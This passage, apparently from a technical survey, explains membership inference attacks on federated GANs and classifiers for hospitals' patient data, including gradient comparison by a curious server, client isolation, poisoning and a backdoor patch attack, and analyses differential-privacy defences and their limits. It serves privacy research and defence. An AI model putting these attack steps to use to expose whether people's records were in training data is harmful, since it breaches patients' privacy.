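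Before fitting the distribution, the server discards any value more than three standard deviations above the other clients' mean, in case one of those clients holds the record. However, the paper usually uses ten clients, and with nine other clients, no value can be more than about 2.83 standard deviations above their mean, so the filter never removes anything in that setup. This should do little harm, because if another client does hold the record, its high value correctly makes the target client look less likely to hold it.

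The next table gives the share of members that the attack found at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The first four rows cover federated classifiers, and the last two cover a federated diffusion model, which generates images but is not a GAN.

| Model | Images | Best earlier attack | *FedMIA* | AUC of *FedMIA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Colour photographs | 54.7% | 67.0% | 0.89 |
| AlexNet | Skin diseases | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0.87 |
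| ResNet18 | Colour photographs | 44.0% | 68.7% | 0.89 |
| ResNet18 | Skin diseases | 32.2% | 31.8% | 0.62 |
| Diffusion model | Tiny-ImageNet | 2.4% | 4.5% | 0.59 |
| Diffusion model | Colour photographs | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.62 |

For most of the classifiers, the server could identify about two thirds of a client's records while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand. The AUC again understates the risk in the fourth row, where it is only 0.62 but the attack found almost a third of the members. The diffusion model leaked far less, though the attack still found 3% of the members, thirty times what guessing would find. Its clients sent only small learned prompts rather than a whole network, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the type of model.

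Adding clients strengthened the attack by giving the server a better baseline. With three hospitals, the server has only two values to compare against in each round, so *FedMIA* should work less well on them than on the paper's ten clients. Larger client datasets did not weaken the attack. Pooling more patients makes the attack harder for a recipient, but the hospitals cannot rely on the same protection against the server.

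When clients held very different classes of images, the attack found over 98% of members. Zhu and colleagues note that this is partly because the class label alone gives a good guess when a client holds only one class. Similarly, if only the third hospital treats young people, its updates will tend to point towards the gradient of any young patient, including those who were never in the data.

Zhu and colleagues also tried six defences, such as adding noise to the updates and sending only part of them. Even the strongest left some leakage when the model stayed useful. Encryption that hides the individual updates does block the attack. The threat from an honest-but-curious server also extends beyond small image models. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same attacker for language models.

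### What another client can find out

The more clients contribute to the average, the harder it is for one of them to detect a single person's data in it. In a test on colour photographs, Nasr and colleagues found that a client's attack accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 78.1% with three and 67.2% with five. The participants' image sets overlapped, which makes the exact values hard to interpret. On the discharge records, where the sets did not overlap, a client among four reached 62.4%, only four points less than the server.

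A client that detects a record in the training data does not learn which client held it, but can rule itself out if the record is not in its own data. If only two hospitals took part and one detects patient B, whom it has never treated, B's record must have come from the other. If three took part and the third detects B, the record could have come from either of the other two. Since the first hospital has 6,000 patients and the second has 3,000, the third should put the odds at two to one in favour of the first if it knows nothing else.

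With two clients, each can calculate the other's update from the average. Suppose their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the average of some parameter is 0.28, and the smaller hospital uploaded 0.40. It can subtract its own share, 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, and divide the remaining 0.18 by 0.75 to get the other hospital's value, 0.24. Repeating this for every parameter gives it the other hospital's complete network, the same one the server sees. Two of three hospitals could work together to do the same to the third. Encrypting the uploads would not prevent this, because the calculation needs only the average, which every client has to receive.

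### Interfering with the training

An attacker willing to break the protocol can alter the model to make members easier to identify. In Nasr and colleagues' method, the attacker changes the model so that its loss on the target record rises, then uploads the result. If another client holds the record, its next round of training sharply lowers the loss again. If none does, no client's training specifically corrects the increase. Repeating this over many rounds widens the gap between members and non-members. On the discharge records, this raised an attacking client's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.4%.

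The server can also isolate a hospital. It pretends to run the usual averaging but sends that hospital's own model back each time. The hospital then unknowingly trains alone, and its network fits its own patients more and more closely. Isolation raised accuracy on the discharge records by about three points, and combining it with the first method raised it by about five. These gains are modest, and the tests with a raised loss used only 100 members and 100 non-members.

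Altered updates may look suspicious, so later attacks try to disguise them. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, mix updates from wrongly labelled target records with updates from normal ones. They keep the mixture no further from the honest updates than some honest updates are from each other. A server that discards outliers may then throw out an honest client's update instead. The paper proposes a stricter filter that reduces the attack's success, but such filters must inspect individual updates, which encryption would hide.

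Poisoning can also work on federated GANs, although the published test aimed to spoil the generated images rather than reveal members. Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, added small patches to one client's training images. That client's discriminator overfitted to the patches and disrupted its generator's training, and averaging the generators then spread the damage to every client. The attack shows that a client can influence the others through the generator alone. The server could limit the damage by giving less weight to clients whose generators had unusual losses.

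### Attacks that use a GAN as a tool

Many papers that mention GANs, federated learning and attacks don't study a federated GAN. In these papers, the hospitals would be training a classifier, and the attacker would privately build a GAN to extract information from it. Most of these attacks don't determine whether a given record was in a client's data, although *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes them as a way to do so.

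*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes the best-known attack during training. Suppose the victim has images of the digits 3 and 1, and the attacker, another client, has only images of 1. The attacker uses the shared classifier as a discriminator and trains a generator to produce images that the classifier labels as 3. The attacker then assigns these fakes to some other class, trains the classifier on them and uploads the resulting update. In the next round, the victim's training has to separate real 3s from the fakes, so the victim's update reveals more detail about what a real 3 looks like.

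This produces typical examples of a class but does not test whether a particular image was in the training data. The two can be close when a class consists of photographs of one person, as in one of the paper's experiments, where the generated face resembles the victim's, but they differ greatly when a class contains thousands of patients. Hitaj and colleagues report that record-level differential privacy does not stop their attack. This is because it is designed to limit the influence of a single record, not to hide the general appearance of a class, which depends on many records. Their result therefore does not show that record-level differential privacy fails against membership inference.

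*Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack called mGAN-AI, in which the server runs the GAN. The discriminator predicts whether an image is real, which class it belongs to and whether it came from the victim. The server has none of the victim's images to train that last prediction, so it searches for artificial images that would have produced the victim's update. It also needs a separate set of real images. In one test, only the victim's digits were rotated, and the attack generated rotated digits. In another, the victim held photographs of people wearing glasses, and the attack generated faces with glasses. The server therefore learns what distinguishes one client's data, for example that a hospital's patients are unusually young, but the attack doesn't determine whether patient B's record was in the training data. Wang and colleagues also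 found that Hitaj's attack failed to converge with 20 clients, because averaging diluted the effect of the attacker's fake images.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Model-Level Membership Privacy Leakage*, do claim to infer membership. Their attacker is a client that generates images of every class, trains a new classifier on them and uses it to predict the class of each candidate record. If the victim has declared that it holds this class, the attacker answers "member". The attack assumes that no two clients hold the same class, and it worked less well as the victim held more classes. More importantly, the candidates all came from some participant's training data. If the victim had declared 7s, the attacker would also answer "member" for an image of a 7 that nobody had trained on. The attack thus finds the likely owner of a record already known to be a member. The hospitals' attacker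 would learn nothing from it, because all three hospitals treat the same disease.

### Which results apply to a discriminator

Gradient-based attacks should also work on a federated GAN, because they need a loss for each record but not a class label. A discriminator is a classifier with two classes, real and synthetic, and every patient's record belongs to the real class. Its loss on a patient $x$ is $-\log D(x)$, so the server can compute the gradient and compare it with each hospital's discriminator update, as in *FedMIA*. Isolating a hospital doesn't require labels either. A curious client would raise the loss on patient B by training its own discriminator to classify B's record as synthetic, and then check whether the averaged discriminator's score for B recovers. *Membership Information Leakage in Federated Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes passive and active attacks by a client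 on another kind of model that learns without class labels.

It is less certain how well these attacks would work. A classifier can drive its loss on the training records almost to zero, but a discriminator is trained against a generator that keeps improving. At the theoretical optimum, the discriminator gives every record a score of 0.5, so the loss is log 2 (about 0.69) for every record and doesn't distinguish members from non-members. Real discriminators can be far from that point, as the attacks on centrally trained GANs show. The updates are also harder to interpret because they combine the effect of real patients with that of synthetic ones, which push the scores down. The two effects may largely cancel out for a typical patient like A, who has many synthetic rows nearby, but they would not for B, so unusual patients are probably the most exposed here too.

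Attacks that use a GAN as a tool mostly do not work against federated GANs, because they depend on classes, which a plain discriminator lacks. Some GANs do use classes, such as Jin and Li's, which generates medical images for a chosen label. But an attacker who takes part in training such a GAN usually already has the shared generator and can use it to generate examples of any class without Hitaj's attack.

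### Keeping the discriminators at the hospitals

Because the discriminator may be the most revealing part, clients can keep it local, as they do in Triastcyn and Faltings' scheme. The scheme also uses a secure computation protocol so that the server sees only the average of the generator updates. Neither the server nor another client can then score patient B with a hospital's discriminator or compare B's gradient with that hospital's individual updates.

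The generator remains exposed. Without the secure protocol, the server could generate as many records as it liked from each hospital's generator in each round and look for clusters around B. It would not need outside reference data, since the other two hospitals' generators could supply them. With the protocol, the server and the clients still see the averaged generator every round. At the end of training, they can attack it as a recipient with the generator's parameters would, but they also have a long series of earlier versions to use.

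Keeping the generator on the client instead, as in *PS-FedGAN*, hides even less. The paper proves that, in theory, the generator the server trains against a client's discriminator converges to the client's own generator. The paper presents this as the reason the scheme works, but it also means the server ends up with both networks.

Triastcyn and Faltings measured how much local discriminators reduce image quality by training a digit classifier on synthetic images from their federated GAN and testing it on real ones. With an average of 2,000 images per client, the classifier was 96.2% accurate, compared with 97.4% when the GAN was trained on pooled data. Accuracy fell to 93.4% with 1,000 images per client, as many as the third hospital has, and to 79.5% with 500. Surprisingly, the federated GAN did better when each client held two kinds of digit, possibly because a discriminator with little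 data learns more easily when the data are less varied.

The scheme does not offer standard differential privacy. Triastcyn and Faltings found it extremely difficult to train GANs with enough noise for a meaningful guarantee, and knew of no sound method that worked beyond very simple datasets. Part of the difficulty is that the total noise grows with the number of parameters. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each of a million parameters forms a vector with a length of about 1,000, while the length of the useful gradient does not grow in the same way.

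They estimated the privacy loss of a typical person instead. Retraining the GAN without each person would have taken too long, so they simulated it:

1. Pick a real record at random.
2. Delete the synthetic records nearest to it. The number to delete is the ratio of synthetic to real records, so with equal numbers it is one.
3. Estimate how much the distribution of the synthetic data has changed.
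4. Repeat this for many records, and calculate an upper bound on the average change.

For digits, the bound was between 0.002 and 0.012, which means that one person's record changes the probability of an outcome by about 1% or less on average. Triastcyn and Faltings acknowledge that this is weaker than differential privacy, and it could be badly misleading for patients like B. The simulation assumes that each person accounts for the same number of synthetic records. If the generator had memorised B and produced ten near-copies, deleting one would change almost nothing. Even if the estimate for B were correct, averaging would hide it. The probability they attach to the bound, 10⁻¹⁵, is the chance that the average exceeds it, not the chance that someone is exposed. The estimate also covers only the synthetic data, not what the server and clients see during training.

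Their experiments do not show how well the scheme resists membership inference. They tried a standard attack but left it out of the evaluation because it did little better than guessing even against the unprotected baseline, so it could not show whether the defence worked. They instead reported an attack meant to reconstruct faces from a classifier. Software detected a face in 25.5% of the reconstructions when the classifier had trained on real photographs, and in 1.2% when it had trained on the GAN's output. This is evidence about classifiers trained on the synthetic data. They left active attackers for future work.

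A year later, *GS-WGAN* (Chen, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) combined local discriminators with differential privacy. Each client adds noise only to the feedback its discriminator sends to the generator, before that feedback leaves the client, so the privacy guarantee holds even if the server is untrustworthy.

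## Adding differential privacy noise to the discriminator

According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), the most common method is to add noise while the GAN trains, usually to the discriminator, because that network processes the real records. This protects the records from anyone who sees the discriminator, the generator or the synthetic table. *GS-WGAN* adds no noise to the discriminator itself, so the discriminator must never leave the client.

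### What the guarantee means for an attacker

Suppose the hospitals could train their GAN once with patient B's record and once without it. Training is random, so either run could end in many different generators. Differential privacy requires that no outcome be much more likely in one run than in the other. A training procedure $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two tables $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs:

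$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With ε = 1.39 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about four times as likely with B's record as without it. A positive δ allows rare exceptions, which can be serious. A procedure that published each patient's record with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.0001, it would publish one record on average, so the hospitals should choose a smaller δ. The meaning of "differ in one record" also varies between papers. Some delete the record, while others replace it with another. A replacement is a deletion plus an addition, so the same training can have up to twice the ε when records are replaced.

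The limit on an attacker follows directly. Let $S$ be all the outputs that would lead the insurer to answer "member" for patient B. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) uses this inequality to limit the success of any membership attack. *Federated Synthetic Data Generation with Stronger Security Guarantees* (Ghavamipour, Turkmen and colleagues, 2023) reports ε = 1.39 at δ = 0.0001 for a federated GAN with a noise multiplier of 1.0. Since $e^{1.39}$ is about 4.01, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% is at most 4.01 × 0.1% + 0.01%, or about 0.41%. An insurer who accepts ten false alarms among 10,000 non-members can expect to find at most 41 of the 10,000 members.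 The limit holds for each patient separately, so an unusual patient like B has the same guarantee as A. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, the reported ε is 8.49. Since $e^{8.49}$ is about 4,866, the limit becomes 487%, which rules out no attack because a true positive rate can't exceed 100%.

The same reasoning applies to the insurer's "non-member" answers and gives 1 − FPR ≤ $e^{\varepsilon}$(1 − TPR) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging produces a limit on the membership advantage, which Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, proved:

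$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

At ε = 1.39 this limit is 0.60, which would allow an attack with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The guarantee is therefore strong against an attacker who needs to be nearly certain but weak against one who can tolerate many errors. Earlier limits were looser. Yeom and colleagues' formula, $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, gives 3.0, although the advantage can never exceed 1, and Erlingsson and colleagues' formula gives 0.75. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that some procedures reach the newest limit, so nobody can tighten it from ε and δ alone.

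More detail about the noise can tighten this limit. A single training run satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, and *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) argues for reporting the whole curve of achievable error rates instead of one pair. A Gaussian curve, which has one parameter, μ, fits many practical algorithms well. *On Choosing the $\mu$ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that the attack is then as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. The table compares the limits from one pair with those from a Gaussian curve that just satisfies the same pair, for three of the ε values that Ghavamipour and colleagues report.

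| ε at δ = 0.0001 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, from the pair | TPR at 0.1% FPR, from the curve | Advantage, from the pair | Advantage, from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.41% | 0.38% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2.47 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 8.49 | no limit | 12% | over 0.99 | 0.67 |

An ε of 8.49 may therefore offer some protection even where the standard formula guarantees none. The 12% figure is not guaranteed for this GAN, however, because the curve for its training may have a different shape. All these limits hold even against an attacker who already knows every other record in the table. Real attackers know much less, and measured attack success is usually far below the limits.

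### One training step with noise

The standard way to obtain the guarantee is DP-SGD, a version of ordinary gradient training that limits and blurs the contribution of each record. Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023), in *Private GANs, Revisited*, give the steps for a GAN. With batches of about 128 patients, the first hospital would train its discriminator as follows:

1. Include each of the 6,000 patients in the batch independently, with probability 128/6,000, or 2.1%.
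2. Generate 128 synthetic records.
3. Compute the gradient of the discriminator's loss separately for each record.
4. If a gradient is longer than a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$ without changing its direction. This is called clipping.
5. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to the total for every parameter. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
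6. Divide by 256, the expected number of real and synthetic records, and update the discriminator with the result.

Suppose the discriminator has only two parameters and $C$ = 1. Patient A's gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Patient B's is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). B's record can now move the total by at most 1, and with a noise multiplier of 1, the noise on each parameter is typically about as large. Someone who sees the noisy total therefore learns little about whether B was in the batch. Cutting B's influence to a fifth helps protect B's privacy, but it also makes the synthetic table less likely to represent people like B.

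The synthetic records contain no private information beyond what the generator has already learned, so clipping their gradients is optional, and Bie and colleagues do it for convenience.

Their discriminator has over a million parameters, so the noise vector added at each step is much longer than the sum of the clipped gradients. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and largely cancels out over time, while the useful part of the gradient accumulates.

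Clipping limits a patient's influence only if that patient affects no gradient but their own. Batch normalisation, a common component of image GANs, violates this condition. It rescales the values inside the network using their mean and spread across the batch, so B's presence changes the other 127 patients' gradients. Each of those gradients could change by up to 2 even after clipping, so in the worst case removing B would move the total by 255 instead of 1, and the noise would be far too small. Bie and colleagues removed batch normalisation, and Ghavamipour and colleagues used group normalisation, which computes the mean and spread within a single record. In principle the generator could keep batch normalisation, because its batches contain only synthetic records.

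### Why the generator needs no noise of its own

By the post-processing property, a differentially private result stays private whatever anyone does with it afterwards, as long as they do not go back to the data. The generator learns about the patients only through the discriminator, which is already private, so the generator and any synthetic table it produces have the same ε and δ, however many rows the hospitals release. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) gives the generator's indirect contact with the data as a key reason that private GANs resist membership attacks better than private diffusion models.

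The condition about not going back to the data is easy to violate. If the hospitals trained ten private generators and released the one whose output best matched their real patients, the choice would reveal something about those patients. *iGRAIL* (2026), a federated scheme for hospitals that adds noise to each institution's discriminator, states explicitly that all access to private records must go through the privacy accounting.

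To keep training stable, *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (2025) adds noise only on the generator's side, as Chen and colleagues do. This rules out averaging the discriminators on an untrusted server. The amount of noise also needs care, because clipping the generator's gradient for each random vector does not limit one patient's influence. A single patient's record can change the discriminator, and through it the gradients for all the random vectors. *iGRAIL*'s guarantee relies on post-processing instead of this kind of clipping.

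### Adding up the privacy loss

Each DP-SGD step reveals a little about the training data, and an attacker who sees many versions of the discriminator can combine what they reveal. The simplest way to bound the total privacy loss is to add up the ε and δ of every step, but this is far too pessimistic because it assumes that every step leaks as much as the noise allows.

Rényi accounting instead tracks a kind of average. For a chosen number $\lambda$ greater than 1, a step has a Rényi loss of $\rho$ if

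$$\frac{1}{\lambda - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim M(D')}\left[\left(\frac{p_{D}(\theta)}{p_{D'}(\theta)}\right)^{\lambda}\right] \le \rho$$

where $p_D(\theta)$ and $p_{D'}(\theta)$ are the probability densities of the output $\theta$ with and without the record (the inequality must also hold with the two tables swapped). A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to outputs that reveal a lot. These losses simply add up over $T$ steps, and one formula converts the total back:

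$$\varepsilon = T\rho + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda - 1}$$

Suppose a hospital uses all its records at every step, with a noise multiplier of 10, for 100 steps. With Gaussian noise, each step has a Rényi loss of $\lambda/(2\sigma^2)$, or $\lambda/200$, so the 100 steps total $\lambda/2$. For δ = 0.0001, ε is smallest when $\lambda$ is about 5.3, which gives ε = 4.8. Under the simple method, each step would have ε = 0.53 and δ = 0.000001, so the total would be ε = 53 and δ = 0.0001.

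Choosing batches at random reduces the privacy loss further, because most steps do not use B's record and the attacker does not know which ones do. Software computes the resulting loss numerically. In one of Bie and colleagues' settings, with 60,000 images, batches of 128 and a noise multiplier of 1, a limit of ε = 10 allowed 450,000 discriminator steps.

A different accounting method changes only what the hospitals can prove, not how much actually leaks. Erlingsson and colleagues show this with a centrally trained classifier whose ε was 8,421 by simple addition and 10 by Rényi accounting. A newer exact method lowered Bie and colleagues' value from 10 to 9.32 for the same GANs. An ε is therefore hard to interpret without its accounting method and training details. Ghavamipour and colleagues describe clients with 6,000 images each, batches of 128 and 20 passes through the data, which is about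 940 steps. With a noise multiplier of 1.0, the usual accounting gives an ε between 3 and 4 for this training, so their 1.39 may be too low.

### Protecting one record or a whole client

The guarantee so far covers one record. With federated learning, the designers can also choose to hide everything that one client holds. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, designed DP-FedAvg-GAN for phones, where the client is a single person. Each round works as follows:

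1. The server picks some users at random and sends them the current generator and discriminator.
2. Each user's phone trains the discriminator for a few steps on the user's own data, without noise.
3. The phone clips the whole change in the discriminator to length $S$ and sends it to the server.
4. The server averages the changes and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zS/m$, where $z$ is the noise multiplier and $m$ is the number of users in the round.
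5. The server trains the generator against the new discriminator. This needs no user data, so it can happen entirely on the server.

They tested the method on handwriting images from 3,400 people. The synthetic images were good enough to reveal a software bug that had swapped black and white on some phones. But with only ten users per round and a noise multiplier of 0.01, ε was about 10 million, which offers effectively no protection. The paper's lower ε values, between 1.39 and 2.38, are calculations for an app with 2 million users, 1,000 of whom take part in each round.

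The calculation relies on the noise in an average shrinking as the number of users grows. The experiment used a clipping limit of 0.1, a noise multiplier of 0.01 and 10 users, so the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.0001. With 1,000 users, a noise multiplier of 1 gives the same standard deviation, 1 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.0001. The larger version should therefore produce images of similar quality, but Augenstein and colleagues did not run it.

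Client-level privacy would not suit the three hospitals. With only three clients, the same noise multiplier and clipping limit would give noise with a standard deviation of 0.033, more than 300 times that in the experiment. The server also could not sample a few clients at random from a large population. Client-level privacy would also be self-defeating, because the synthetic table would have to look much the same whether or not the first hospital, with 60% of the patients, had taken part. Hospitals need record-level privacy or, better, privacy for each patient.

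### Who adds the noise

The phones in DP-FedAvg-GAN send their model updates without noise, so the privacy guarantee protects against other users and recipients of the generator, but not against the server, which everyone has to trust. If each client adds noise during its own training, as in Ghavamipour and colleagues' scheme and *iGRAIL*, the guarantee also protects against the server. The privacy accounting includes every training step, so the guarantee holds even if the server stores every version of a hospital's discriminator.

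The total noise is larger when the hospitals don't rely on the server to add it. If they sent their clipped gradients to a trusted server after every step, the server could add noise once to protect every patient. If each of the three hospitals adds that much noise itself, the noise in the total is √3, or about 1.7, times as large. With 100 clients, it would be ten times as large. Encryption can let each client add a smaller share of noise that is enough only when combined with the others.

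When each hospital adds its own noise, the smallest has the weakest privacy guarantee unless it adjusts its training. With batches of 128, a given patient has a 2.1% chance of being in each batch at the first hospital and a 12.8% chance at the third, which has 1,000 patients. Over the same number of steps, each patient at the third hospital therefore contributes about six times as often. The third hospital could use smaller batches, but the same amount of noise would then be added to fewer patients' gradients, making its updates noisier.

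In *Private FL-GAN* (2020), Xin, Yang and colleagues combined the noise with a Lipschitz limit, which restricts how quickly the discriminator's score can change when its input changes. Some GANs need such a limit anyway to train well. Differential privacy needs a limit on how much one record can change a result, which determines how much noise to add. Their method links these two limits. They returned to the subject in *Federated Synthetic Data Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022).

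According to Ghavamipour and colleagues, the clients in *Private FL-GAN* train one after another, each passing the model to the next. The second hospital would then receive the first hospital's model directly, before any averaging, and could examine it as closely as a server examines an upload. Only the noise protects the first hospital's patients at that point. Training also takes longer with each added client, because the clients cannot train at the same time.

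### People with more than one record

Record-level privacy protects a person only to the extent that the person has one record. If the hospitals' table had a row for each admission instead of each patient, someone with three admissions would affect three rows. The limit on the attacker then applies three times over: the highest true positive rate for one record becomes the false positive rate in the next calculation. With ε = 1.39, δ = 0.0001 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limits are:

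| Records per person | Limit on the true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41% |
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 5 or more | no limit |

The sickest patients probably have the most admissions, so they probably get the least protection. A hospital can avoid this by merging each patient's admissions into one row, or by clipping the combined gradient of all the patient's rows. Neither method helps with a patient who attended two of the hospitals, because the hospitals cannot match their records without revealing who their patients are.

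Records of different people can also be related. Humphries and colleagues tested attacks on centrally trained classifiers when the members shared something that the non-members lacked, such as coming from the same hospital or health region. The attacks became much more successful, and they could be perfect even with differential privacy in an artificial case where a clustering algorithm separated members from non-members. As with Hitaj and colleagues' attack, this does not contradict the guarantee, which does not cover what many records have in common.

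### Why noise destabilises training, and a remedy

Noise makes the discriminator worse at its task but doesn't change the generator's training steps. In Bie and colleagues' centrally trained GANs for handwritten digits, a discriminator without noise correctly classified images as real or synthetic about 60% of the time. With noise, accuracy fell almost immediately to 50%, which is no better than chance, and never recovered. A generator learns nothing useful from such a discriminator and eventually produces only a few kinds of image, a failure known as mode collapse.

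They address this by taking more discriminator steps between generator steps. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because only discriminator steps use real data and their total number stays the same. With 50 discriminator steps for each generator step, the 450,000 discriminator steps allow 9,000 generator steps. The table shows the results, with ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001 in every row with noise. The last column is a classifier's accuracy on real digits after training only on synthetic ones.

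| Training | Discriminator steps per generator step | FID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 3.4 | 97.0% |
| Noise multiplier 1 | 1 | 205.3 | 40.3% |
| Noise multiplier 0.45, far fewer steps in total | 1 | 127.1 | 57.5% |
| Noise multiplier 1 | 50 | 18.5 | 93.0% |
| Larger batches | 5 | 13.2 | 94.0% |
| Larger batches | adaptive | 12.8 | 95.1% |

Using less noise helped much less, because the privacy limit then allowed far fewer steps. Too many discriminator steps also did harm. With 200 per generator step, the generator had too few steps left to finish learning. Two results support the explanation that the extra discriminator steps compensate for the noise. Without noise, going from one step to ten made the images worse. And when Bie and colleagues trained a GAN without noise and then switched the noise on, the images deteriorated with few discriminator steps but kept improving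 with 50.

The adaptive version starts with one discriminator step per generator step and increases that number when the discriminator's accuracy falls below a threshold. It measures accuracy only on synthetic images, so the check uses no private data. Trying many settings on real patient data would use up privacy budget.

With the right number of steps, this plain use of DP-SGD outperformed all the more elaborate private GANs that Bie and colleagues compared it with, including *GS-WGAN* and PATE-GAN. Diffusion models with differential privacy still produced better digits. The experiments used only images, but the 2025 survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* reports that DTGAN, a GAN for tables, also trained more stably and produced more useful data with DP-SGD on the discriminator.

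Taking many discriminator steps per generator step is easier in a federated GAN when each hospital adds its own noise than when the server adds it. A hospital can run 50 noisy discriminator steps locally before it trains the generator, without sending anything. In DP-FedAvg-GAN, the server adds noise once per round, so 50 noisy discriminator updates would take 50 rounds of communication for each generator update. Augenstein and colleagues found that one discriminator round per generator round worked well, but they tested this with almost no noise.

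## How much the noise reduces attacks, and what it costs in data quality

An ε of 10 rules out almost no attack on paper, yet attacks on GANs trained at that setting can fail completely. Sebag and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits, with GANs and diffusion models that they trained centrally. They trained the target models on images from one half of the collection and gave the other half to the attacker. The attack on a GAN works as follows:

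1. Train 20 shadow GANs on random parts of the attacker's half, with the same design and privacy settings as the target.
2. Score the attacker's images with each shadow GAN's discriminator, noting which images that GAN trained on.
3. Train a classifier to tell members from non-members by these scores.
4. Apply the classifier to the scores that the target's discriminator gives to the candidate images.

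The attacker therefore needs outputs from the target's discriminator. A recipient of synthetic data would not normally have them, but a server that averages both the generator and the discriminator would.

The table shows the attack's AUC and the images' FID. Every row with noise uses δ = 0.00001. The adaptive GAN uses Bie and colleagues' method, which adds discriminator steps when the discriminator falls behind the generator.

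| ε | GAN: AUC | GAN: FID | Adaptive GAN: AUC | Adaptive GAN: FID | Diffusion: AUC | Diffusion: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.74 | 5.1 | – | – | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 39.7 | 0.51 | 18.6 | 0.60 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 101.8 | 0.49 | 34.1 | 0.55 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 183.2 | 0.48 | 73.2 | 0.52 | 72.9 |

Without noise, the attack on the GAN flagged 88% of members and 39% of non-members, a membership advantage of 0.49. At ε = 10 it flagged 57% and 56%, which is no better than guessing. Lowering ε from 10 to 1 gave almost no further protection against this attack but more than quadrupled the FID. Adaptive training more than halved the FID at every setting and did not help the attacker.

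These results are encouraging for the hospitals, but they are averages, and Sebag and colleagues do not report how many members the attack finds at a very low false positive rate. The attacker also sees only the final discriminator, whereas the server in a federated GAN could compare versions from every round.

### Whether diffusion models leak more

Noise protected the diffusion models less well than the adaptive GAN. At ε = 1, the attack on the diffusion models flagged 36% of members and 26% of non-members, an advantage of 0.10. The attack's advantage against the adaptive GAN, which had nearly the same FID, was 0.01 at the same ε.

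However, Sebag and colleagues used different attacks on the two kinds of model. On the diffusion models, they used a likelihood-ratio attack, which compares how probable a record's error would be for a member and for a non-member. On the GANs, they used the simpler classifier described above. The two attacks did about equally well without noise, but the likelihood-ratio attack may work better when the signal is weak. If so, part of the gap comes from the attacks rather than the models.

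Sebag and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the gap, based on stability. Training is stable if removing one record changes the model's loss on any record by at most a small amount β. They show that an attack that compares a score with a threshold then has a limited advantage:

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le 2\,Q\,L_s\,\beta, \qquad \beta \le \frac{2LC}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

Here $Q$ is the maximum of the scores' probability density, $L_s$ limits how fast the score changes with the loss, and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters. $C$ is the clipping limit, $m$ is the number of training records, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$.

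A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its training multiplies each error by a weight:

$$w(s) = \frac{s^2 + d^2}{(s\,d)^2}$$

where $s$ is the amount of noise in the image and $d$ is the spread of the data. With $d$ = 0.5, the weight is 5 at $s$ = 1 and about 10,000 at $s$ = 0.01. Large weights make $L$ large, so the limit on the advantage is much higher for a diffusion model than for a GAN. Diffusion models also usually train for more steps.

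But a model with a higher limit can still leak less. If the limits were 0.9 for the diffusion model and 0.2 for the GAN, the true advantages could be 0.05 and 0.15. The limits also don't depend on the amount of privacy noise, because the proof uses the same noise in the two runs it compares. When the noise differs between the runs, the paper's limit gains a term that grows with the noise, which wrongly suggests that more noise makes a model easier to attack.

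The weights are a doubtful explanation in any case. Clipping caps every gradient at length $C$, so large weights can't give one record more than the permitted influence on the parameters. The weights enter the limit only when the proof converts a change in the parameters into a change in the weighted loss. The attacker's score is the unweighted error, and a limit derived directly for that error would contain no weights. The proof also assumes that the two runs make identical updates whenever the removed record is not in the batch. This is false once the record has changed the parameters, because the two runs then compute their gradients at different parameter values.

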